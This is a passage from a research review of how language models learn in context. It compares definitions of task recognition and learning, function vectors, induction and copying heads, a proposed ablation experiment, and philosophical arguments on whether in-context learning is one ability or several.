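An experimental condition can't be identical to a model component, but it can correspond to one. Recognition and learning would correspond to two kinds of attention head if ablating one kind impaired performance with random labels but not abstract labels, and ablating the other did the reverse. Yang, Cho and Inoue came closest to testing this with their scrambled texts and arbitrary labels, but they use "recognition" in a different sense from Pan and colleagues.

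### The meanings of "task recognition"

Yang, Cho and Inoue describe recognition as working out the set of possible labels, and attribute their definition to Pan and colleagues. Pan and colleagues' definition is broader, because it also includes applying what the model knows from pretraining, which often lets it choose the right label. Even their smallest models beat chance when given examples with random labels, which they could not have done by knowing only which labels were possible.

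Gibson, Cui and Reddy's "task recognition head" uses pairs of states to find a stored chain. Suppose a language model saw reversed sentiment labels in pretraining and recalled them because the demonstrations paired complaints with "positive". In Gibson, Cui and Reddy's terms this would be retrieval, but Pan and colleagues would count it as learning because it depends on how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels.

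The simpler memorising circuit in the same transformers most closely matches Pan and colleagues' definition. It identifies a chain from how often each state occurs and ignores the order. Gibson, Cui and Reddy also redirected this circuit's predictions by swapping its task vector, with much the same result as in the circuit that uses pairs. A successful transplant therefore doesn't show which kind of recognition produced the vector.

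Kim writes that schema and binding align with recognition and learning, but Kim's own data give reason to doubt this. If the schema were recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense, it should matter most where the model already knows the answers. Kim found the opposite: across 28 combinations of task and model, reliance on the schema correlated at −0.60 with prior knowledge. Measured as a percentage of the improvement from demonstrations, reliance averaged 112% on the tasks with less prior knowledge and 69% on the others. This percentage can become very large when the improvement is small, and it reached 520% for one model on matching letters with numbers. Even so, a schema that works on arbitrary pairs of letters and numbers can't consist of applying known answers.

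Binding doesn't match task learning either. Kim's model has to retrieve the prompt's pairing of Tim with basketball when Tim appears again. Exact copying can solve this repeated-query case, whereas Pan and colleagues test whether a model can apply a mapping to a new input. The errors also look like copying errors. In a small test, OPT-1.3B failed 11 times. Eight of those answers came from another demonstration, and none was the answer the model ranked highest without demonstrations.

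| Term | Needs a task known from training? | Uses the pairing? | Can select the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition (Pan and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, from prior knowledge |
| Recognition (Yang, Cho and Inoue) | No | No | No, only the possible labels |
| Recognition of a stored chain (Gibson, Cui and Reddy) | Yes | Yes, in the circuit for pairs | Yes |
| Schema (Kim) | No | Not tested | No, only the kind of answer |

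These conflicts are about terminology, and using separate names for label-space recognition, recognition without pairs and retrieval removes them. Without separate names, findings can seem to contradict each other. For example, Yang, Cho and Inoue place induction heads under recognition, but in Gibson, Cui and Reddy's transformers these heads allow the model to handle new chains. Both can be right, because a head that collects labels from the prompt shows which answers are possible, and if it also selects the labels that fit the query, it supplies the mapping too.

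### Where function vectors belong

Researchers have linked function vectors both to recognition and to few-shot accuracy in general. Yang, Cho and Inoue argue that models do badly without demonstrations mainly because they fail to recognise the possible labels, and that task vectors work by supplying this information. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that function-vector heads are the main source of few-shot performance.

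The difference comes largely from the prompts each team used for comparison. Yang, Cho and Inoue inserted head outputs into prompts without demonstrations, where a head can help greatly just by making the possible labels more likely. Yin and Steinhardt used the function-vector score from Todd and colleagues, which starts from prompts with shuffled labels. These prompts already contain every input and every label, so a head that only supplied the label set would add little. To score highly, a head has to restore something that the shuffling damaged or strengthen a signal that survived it.

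In Todd and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J, shuffled demonstrations alone recovered part of the few-shot accuracy. Recognizing the task without correct pairs could explain that part, along with the format and wording of the examples. Adding the vector recovered most of the rest, so the vector probably carries information that normally comes from correct pairs. On familiar tasks such as antonyms and capitals, this fits Gibson, Cui and Reddy's idea of retrieval better than Pan and colleagues' idea of recognition.

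Differences in method thus explain the conflicting results on function vectors for familiar tasks, but those for new mappings remain unexplained. Four of Yin and Steinhardt's 19 test tasks involve binding, in which a model must keep track of which things the prompt has linked, but an average over all 19 could hide a different result on those four. Wang also found that the heads differ in their effect, with some making the correct answer more likely and others making it less likely.

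### Small overlap and high correlation

Yang, Cho and Inoue cite Yin and Steinhardt for a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. But Yin and Steinhardt report little or no overlap among the top-scoring heads of each type and only a correlation between the two scores, so this conflict is only about wording.

The overlap figures are also imprecise because the groups are small. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so an overlap of 5% to 15% means that the two groups share one to three heads. Pythia 70M has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head and the overlap can only be 0% or 100%. Finding no overlap in a model this small is very weak evidence that the two groups are distinct.

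Which heads count as induction heads depends on how researchers test for them. Todd and colleagues found that the most influential heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, much as induction heads would. But several heads with fairly large effects did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. Some heads would therefore count as induction heads in a test on few-shot prompts but not in a test on repeated random tokens.

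The overlap becomes large if "induction" includes abstract patterns. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares function-vector scores with scores for symbolic induction heads, which predict the next variable in a pattern such as ABA. Wessel reports a correlation of 0.82. The study suggests that the output of these heads can count as a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt measured token copying, so this doesn't contradict their findings. They also deliberately avoided correlations over all heads, most of which score low on both measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

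Studies may really conflict on the effect of removing heads with high induction scores. Removing them hurt performance on Crosbie and Shutova's foo/bar tasks, but had little effect in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models when function-vector heads were left in place. Gao and Gao found that removing 16 high-induction heads from Llama-3.2-3B raised the margin for the correct label by about one nat. Those 16 heads had been keeping the reader heads' attention on the first token of the prompt, which held no label to copy.

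Part of this disagreement could come from the replacement values. Crosbie and Shutova replaced each head's output with an average over ordinary text. Gao and Gao ran a much larger ablation, replacing the output of every head outside their circuit. When they used averages over ordinary text, the circuit looked no better than a random set of heads. When they used averages over closely matched prompts, they found a clear difference between the two. The models may also differ in how they use these heads. Gao and Gao found similar steps in all three of their models, but different heads carried them out.

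### What to produce and how to express it

Feucht and colleagues compared two of the divisions most directly, because they tested word-copying heads and function-vector heads in the same models on the same prompts. In both Llama models, the head with the highest word-copying score also had the highest function-vector score by a large margin. Across all heads, the two scores had a weak positive correlation.

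A further experiment moved the outputs of each group of heads between translation prompts, such as one asking for the Italian translation of a Spanish word and another asking for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. When the outputs of about 80 word-copying heads were moved from the first prompt to the second, Llama-2-7B produced the first prompt's word, but in Chinese. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads instead made the model give the second prompt's word in Italian.

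| Heads moved from the first prompt | Word in the answer | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word-copying heads | From the first prompt | From the second prompt |
| Function-vector heads | From the second prompt | From the first prompt |

The two groups therefore carry different information, even though the same head ranks first in both. This difference resembles Wessel's result on three-word patterns, where a function vector selected the rule but retrieval heads had to supply the word. Of the proposed divisions, these two agree best, because in both of them one signal specifies the operation and another supplies the content.

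The division between operation and content applies to both task recognition and task learning. A model needs an operation and some content to translate "child" into Italian, which it can do from pretraining, and it also needs both to follow a new rule given in the prompt. A model that had lost its word-copying heads could still identify the task as translation into Italian but have trouble retrieving the word to translate.

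Three teams have also seen simple copying appear before more abstract behaviour during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores. Feucht and colleagues found that some of the best word-copying heads in OLMo-2-7B had earlier scored highly on token copying, although the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. In Gao and Gao's OLMo-2 checkpoints, copying a repeated label appeared first and matching by class appeared last. The one-billion-parameter model never developed class matching and never learned the task. The three teams may have observed the same transition, but nobody has tracked all the scores in the same heads.

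### What the evidence covers

Most of the evidence concerns short answers, often a single token such as a label, the name of a capital city or the next state in a chain. Many experiments score only the first token of the answer. This focus on short answers makes interventions easier to interpret but leaves out tasks in which a model must apply what it has learned over many sentences or steps. Yang, Cho and Inoue's experiments with film reviews are an exception.

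The studies also cover a limited range of models. Researchers have tested closed models, including PaLM with 540 billion parameters, by altering their prompts. Studies of internal mechanisms need access to activations, so they use open models, mostly with fewer than 15 billion parameters and occasionally with 70 billion. None of these studies examined the strongest models of late 2026. Barez and colleagues describe how, more generally, methods for explaining models have fallen behind what the models can do. The stronger models may use the same mechanisms in different proportions, or they may have mechanisms that smaller ones lack.

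Some behaviour also falls outside all five divisions. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave 100 or 200 demonstrations of a hidden rule to four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each example had several attributes with the values low, medium or high. A rule might require that at least two of three attributes take certain values. They made sure that only one rule fit the demonstrations.

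The models often predicted new labels accurately but failed to state the rule. Their stated rules tended to include irrelevant attributes and allow too many values. Even when the researchers gave them the relevant attributes and values, adding one plausible but unnecessary value could make the answer wrong. Training on both stating rules and predicting labels improved the stated rules without making the predictions worse. Applying a rule and stating it are therefore partly separate achievements, but this behavioural evidence doesn't show which components either one depends on.

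### An experiment that could compare them

One experiment could compare most of these divisions by testing a single model on a common set of prompts. OLMo-2 7B would be a good choice because its checkpoints are public and two of the teams have already studied it. To include retrieval and generalisation, researchers could train it further on ordinary text mixed with a known list of invented mappings, and hold out similar ones for testing.

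They would score every head for token copying, word copying, function vectors, label-space recognition and choosing between labels. Next, they would remove equal numbers of heads from each group while protecting those that rank highly on another score, and remove random heads as a control. They would also have to ablate the late MLPs in which Kim located the schema, because removing heads alone would leave that proposal untested. The prompts would vary what the model needs:

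| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Familiar task with random labels | Recognition without pairs |
| Familiar classes with new labels | Learning a label mapping |
| Invented mapping from the training list | Retrieval |
| Invented mapping kept out of training | Generalisation |
| Query that repeats a demonstration | Binding or exact copying |
| Familiar task whose answer is not in the prompt | Performance without copying the answer |

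For each prompt, the researchers would record the total probability of the possible answers separately from the margin between the right answer and the wrong ones. Otherwise a model that stopped producing labels would appear to have lost the mapping as well. For component group $i$ and prompt type $j$, the effect on the margin is

$$E_{ij} = M_j(\text{random components removed}) - M_j(\text{group } i \text{ removed})$$

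where the random components match group $i$ in number and kind. If two groups serve the same function, their effects should be roughly proportional across the prompts. Suppose that removing function-vector heads costs 2 nats on retrieval and 0.2 on generalisation. If removing the choice heads costs 1 and 0.1, the two groups have the same profile at different strengths. If it costs 0.1 and 1, they support different computations.

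Repeating the measurements at earlier checkpoints would show whether the same heads move from token copying to word copying, function vectors and class matching, or whether different heads take over each role.

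## One ability, several abilities or a family of abilities

Even if someone ran this experiment on OLMo-2 7B and got clean results, they would still have to decide when a difference in mechanism splits a scientific category before they could count the abilities. Neuroscientists have faced the same decision about memory, and philosophers of science disagree about the rule.

### When different mechanisms make different kinds

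Surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. to control his epilepsy. He could no longer retain new facts or events, but he could still learn new skills. Neuroscientists concluded that memory for facts and memory for skills are different kinds. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, states the rule behind this conclusion: if two separate mechanisms produce what seemed to be one kind of thing, there are really two kinds.

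Craver argues that the rule has limits. One kidney can fail while the other works, but nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering. Two parts of a system might also both be necessary for some function and do nothing intelligible on their own. A split therefore requires separate mechanisms that also differ in when they operate and what they contribute, or in how they came about. Memory passes this test, since people learn facts by encountering them and skills by practising, and use the two in different ways.

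The parts of a language model involved in in-context learning are related in different ways. Some copying heads can stand in for one another. In the lookup that Gao and Gao traced, neither the class nor the label is useful without the other. Copying a token and producing an answer that isn't in the prompt look more like separate abilities, because a model can do one without the other and they suit different prompts.

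Mechanisms matter to classification because they explain why certain properties occur together. In an influential theory by the philosopher Richard Boyd, many scientific kinds are clusters of properties held together by a mechanism. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) applies this theory to medicine. The process underlying a disease explains why its symptoms, response to treatment and likely course occur together, so a doctor who knows some of them can predict the others.

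Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, objects that mechanisms can't settle a classification by themselves, because convention plays some part in deciding which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends. For example, Gao and Gao's three models perform similar steps with different heads, so they have three mechanisms if we count by heads but only one if we count by steps. An engineer who wants to repair a particular model needs the first count, while someone who wants to predict which prompts will work may need only the second. But whatever researchers choose to count, they still have to find out by experiment what removing it does.

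Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, drops the requirement of a mechanism. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature only while its wiring holds, so having a mechanism doesn't guarantee stability. Some clusters are also stable without one. What makes a category useful, according to Slater, is that finding some of its properties makes the rest likely. He compares this to a clique of five friends: anyone who spots three of them at the mall can expect the other two. In simplified form, a cluster $C$ with parts $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ is a kind if

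$$P_p(C \mid C_i) \ge r \quad \text{for many parts } C_i \text{ and every relevant change } p$$

where $P_p$ is the probability if circumstances changed in way $p$, and $r$ is a threshold that each field sets for itself. Which changes are relevant also depends on the field. An ecologist can rely on a species that evolution is slowly pulling apart, because the change is too slow to matter to ecology.

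For in-context learning, the cluster might consist of learning new label names, improving with more demonstrations and producing answers that are absent from the prompt. If models that do some of these things also do the others, regardless of their size and training data, then in-context learning is one kind by Slater's standard, even if several mechanisms produce it.

### One ability defined by what it does

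No researcher in this debate argues in full that in-context learning is one ability with several mechanisms. This report assembles that position from Brown and colleagues' behavioural definition and a general argument about psychological categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the standard example of pain, which might depend on brain states in mammals and on electronic states in a suitably programmed computer. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) argues that such mechanisms can be truly distinct and still realise one scientific kind, if that kind is central to successful models of cognition.

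On this view, in-context learning is whatever improves a model's answers when the prompt contains demonstrations. Transformers, state space models and the older LSTMs all show this improvement, although they process text differently. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, a single formula predicted how demonstrations and steering would combine, without reference to attention heads or circuits. Someone who only wants to know whether adding examples will help has little reason to care about the model's internal mechanisms.

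But a mammal and a computer that felt pain would each have one mechanism for it. A single language model contains several mechanisms for in-context learning, and an experimenter can remove some and leave others, as surgery did with H.M.'s kinds of memory. Defining in-context learning as improvement from examples may then group together improvements that have little in common. A model that gains from demonstrations with random labels may be unable to follow flipped ones, so knowing that it improves from some examples is little help in predicting how it will respond to others.

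### Several abilities

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, conclude that models acquire in-context learning as several capabilities, each on its own timetable. They designed prompts on which copying and applying a rule give different answers. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, shows three of the four possible combinations and asks for the fourth:

```
small dap = dap-il
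big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
```

Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". A model that reuses the endings from the closest example, "big one", would answer "wug-or-um". Yang, Guo and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 models. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Model size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

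Their training experiments are the best evidence for separate abilities. When SmolLM2-1.7B was trained further on data that included 3% test-style documents, the copied answer's share fell from 82% to near zero, and the model learned to write almost all the missing forms. Similar training did not generally improve the performance of five models with seven or eight billion parameters on two other tests of combining rules. In a separate experiment, SmolLM2-1.7B was trained to answer questions from definitions of labels, terms or rules. Compared with training on the original documents, this raised its accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 percentage points on three classification datasets. Its performance on the word-ending test did not change.

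Models also differ in which kinds of demonstration they can use. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the query or the 10% least similar, and calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{score without the least similar examples}}{\text{score without the most similar examples}}$$

averaged over prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If the two scores are 80% and 64%, the ratio is 1.25, which suggests that the model relies on similar examples. Classification had high ratios, while mathematics and summarisation had ratios close to 1, so Zou and colleagues treated them as tasks that require learning from all the examples.

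On the tasks that rely on similar examples, GLM-4 kept improving beyond 64,000 tokens, while the Llama 3.1 models got worse. On the other tasks, the Llama 3.1 models maintained their performance at 32,000 tokens, but GLM-4 did not. Task difficulty alone can't explain this reversal. But the other tasks are mostly reasoning problems, so the models may differ in how they reason over long texts rather than in how they learn from examples.

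*Unveiling In-Context Learning* found a similar division within models. When a model recognised the task but no demonstration resembled the query, one demonstration gave most of the benefit and adding more helped little. When it did not recognise the task but the prompt included a similar demonstration, it tended to copy that demonstration's label, whether or not the label was correct. When it neither recognised the task nor had a similar demonstration, it often repeated the label of the first one.

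The weakness of this position is that it sets no obvious limit on the number of abilities. If every failure to transfer marked a separate ability, there could be one for each style of prompt. Someone who practises long division for a month may get no better at fractions, yet we still call both arithmetic. Yang, Guo and colleagues note that their synthetic documents shared the test's format, so one would expect improvement to be confined to that format.

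### Stages of one ability

The position that copying, recognition and task representation are stages of one ability is also a construction, based on the circuits researchers have traced. Its best support is Craver's example of parts that do nothing intelligible alone. Similarly, the function vector in Wessel's three-word patterns achieves little without the retrieval heads. Removing the vector's heads would have a different effect from removing the retrieval heads, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the model had two abilities.

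The order in which skills develop fits this position as well. Yang, Guo and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B through training on the word-ending test. To see what controlled its answers, they blocked attention either to the conflicting ending in the closest example or to the requested value, such as "many", and measured how much the balance between the two answers changed. The sequence was as follows:

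| Development in OLMo-2-7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| The requested value begins to matter more than the closest example | Between 336 and 630 billion |
| Accuracy with four answer choices rises above chance | About 1.5 trillion |
| The model writes the missing form without choices | About 3.6 trillion |

The model could copy the new word and recall each ending separately well before it could choose the right combination. Yang, Guo and colleagues count this as evidence of several capabilities, but these could equally be steps towards one, since a model can't combine endings that it can't recall.

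If in-context learning consists of stages, an ability that depends on simpler ones should not appear before them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tested this idea on a wider range of tasks. It found that tasks emerge in a similar order across models, with copying early in all of them. In 19 cases, however, a combined task emerged before one of its components, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved the same component, giving a word's first letter, so the way the study tested that component may explain them.

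More seriously, some of the supposed stages work well alone. A model that only copies can repeat a surname or a line of code, and one that only recognises the possible labels at least gives answers in the right form. These are intelligible achievements, so Craver's exception covers the class and the label within a lookup better than it covers copying as a whole. The stages also vary from task to task, so anyone who calls them stages of one ability still has to explain what makes it the same ability each time.

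### A family of ways to use context

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that learning from demonstrations is a narrow part of something much larger. For them, a setting involves in-context learning if the best predictor that can see the earlier observations $o_1, \ldots, o_t$ has a lower expected loss than the best one that sees only the current observation and its position:

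$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_1, \ldots, o_t))\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_t, t))\big]$$

This includes following instructions and continuing a series of numbers, but also much simpler skills. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", a model has to use the plural "boys" to predict "feed" rather than "feeds". Few-shot prompts differ mainly in that their lines are parallel. For example, "hello" relates to "bonjour" as "thank you" relates to "merci".

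Grouping such different skills can suggest what to study next. Lampinen and colleagues propose that circuits that first develop to handle simple repetition or parallel sentences may later support few-shot learning. Conversely, a model may ignore flipped labels because another kind of learning interferes. Lampinen and colleagues also distinguish learning something new from applying it flexibly, such as learning a function on whole numbers and then using it on letters or subway stops. The heads for examples and those for instructions partly overlap, which fits the idea of a family whose members can share some parts but not all.

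Members of a family can also differ in difficulty. *CL-bench* (2026) tested models, the best of which was GPT-5.1, on tasks that require knowledge from the prompt. On average, the models solved 11.8% of tasks in which they had to discover regularities from data, about six percentage points less than in the other categories, where the prompt stated more of what they needed.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may seem to make the term vacuous, since even a model that only counts short word sequences can adapt to context in a basic way. They reply that a model that uses a truly new definition to answer questions is clearly learning, and that using newly introduced names correctly is only a small step away. This is a good defence of the word "learning" but a weaker one of grouping these abilities together, because no result could count against a family whose members may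 or may not share mechanisms or rise together. Their more specific suggestions about transfer and interference are testable, and Yang, Guo and colleagues' training experiments are evidence that transfer is not automatic.

### Do mechanisms predict performance on new tasks?

People who hold different positions can accept nearly all the same experimental results. The crux is whether differences in mechanism predict differences in performance on tasks that nobody has yet tried. Let $\bar{s}$ be a model's average few-shot score and $m$ a measure of how much it relies on some mechanism, such as copying. Across many models, researchers could then fit

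$$s_{\text{new}} = a + b\,\bar{s} + c\,m$$

to the scores on a new task. If $c$ is close to zero for every mechanism and every new task, the average is all we need, and treating in-context learning as one ability loses nothing. If $c$ is large and changes sign between tasks, a single category hides differences that matter. The stages position makes a more specific prediction, that a weakness in one stage will lower scores on all the tasks that need it and on no others.

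Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, explain why mechanisms should matter. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard stories that test understanding of false beliefs, but considerably worse when the stories were changed slightly. A child's score is informative because of what we assume about how children solve such problems. A model that gets the same score by matching familiar patterns may fail when the story changes.

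Some evidence from in-context learning supports the same conclusion. The model that Sahin and colleagues trained to copy less was worse at repeating text but better on most tasks whose answers never appeared in the demonstrations. Yang, Guo and colleagues examined 16 other public training runs, four of which ended clearly above chance on the word-ending test. In all four, the requested value had begun to matter more than the closest example by the time accuracy exceeded chance. None of the runs that stayed below chance sustained this change. An internal measure therefore tracked success, although only on the same task and in only four successful runs.

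However, Sabry and Belz's copying exercises changed the models' induction heads without improving their few-shot scores. A mechanism may therefore matter for some tasks but barely affect the average score across tasks. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction directly by first measuring mechanisms in many models and then comparing the models' performance on new tasks.

### Whether the scores rise together

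A simpler test, which needs no access to a model's internals, is to check whether models that copy well also tend to recognise tasks and learn new mappings well. No study appears to have measured all three in a large set of models and reported how the scores correlate.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *ICLEval*, come closest. They tested 19 models with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters on exact copying and rule learning, using tasks that depend little on knowledge or language skill. One copying task was to complete a random string that had appeared earlier in ordinary text. Another was to find the entry for a given key in a list with many similar keys. The rule-learning tasks covered formats, word order, statistics such as counts and duplicates, and operations on lists of numbers.

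Chen and colleagues did not report correlations, so the ones below are calculated from their published scores. The last column leaves out LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, which were far better than the other models at finding entries by key.

| Scores compared | All 19 models | Without the three |
|---|---|---|
| Order rules and statistics rules | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Finding an entry by key and average rule learning | 0.62 | 0.07 |
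| Completing a string and average rule learning | 0.01 | 0.56 |

Scores on the two kinds of rule learning clearly rise together. The results for copying are too unstable to support either side, since removing three models changes which copying task seems related to rule learning. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences in string completion mainly to tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so this score may be a poor measure of copying ability. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they aren't independent cases.

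Even a strong correlation would not establish a single ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that one underlying factor, which it interprets as a general capability, accounted for 75% of the variation. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the dominant factor in such analyses appears to mostly reflect model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so separate abilities can correlate across models, just as height and arithmetic skill correlate across children because both increase with age. In Chen and colleagues' data, rule learning also improved with size, which could explain much of the correlation of 0.91.

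The missing study would therefore have to allow for size before comparing scores. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares 54 models on 13 psychological tasks, provides a suitable measure:

$$\delta = \bar{r}_{\text{within}} - \bar{r}_{\text{between}}$$

$\delta$ is the average correlation between tasks of the same type minus the average correlation between tasks of different types. For in-context learning, the types would be copying, recognition and new mappings, with several tests of each. If, after allowing for size, tests of the same type correlated at 0.6 and tests of different types at 0.1, $\delta$ would be 0.5, which would suggest several abilities. If both averages were 0.6, $\delta$ would be zero, as expected for a single ability.

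### One average, two profiles

The practical risk of a single score is visible in two of Chen and colleagues' models, whose averages are nearly identical:

| Task type | ChatGLM3-6B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a string | 90% | 89% |
| Finding an entry by key | 70% | 47% |
| Format rules | 60% | 60% |
| Order rules | 54% | 72% |
| Statistics rules | 32% | 36% |
| Operations on lists | 43% | 52% |
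| Average | 58% | 59% |

Which model scores higher depends on the mix of tasks, even though their averages are similar. For work that is 90% finding entries and 10% reordering words, the expected scores are about 68% for ChatGLM3-6B and 50% for LLaMA2-13B. With the proportions reversed, they are about 56% and 70%. An average is a good guide only if the mix of tasks in the test resembles the mix the model will be used for.

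A benchmark for in-context learning would be more informative if it reported separate scores for familiar tasks, new label names and answers that are absent from the prompt, each next to the score without demonstrations. It should also include queries on which copying and applying the rule give different answers, as in the word-ending test, because otherwise two models could get the same score in different ways. The answer format can also affect the score. OLMo-2-7B began to choose the right word from four options about two trillion training tokens before it could write the word unaided.
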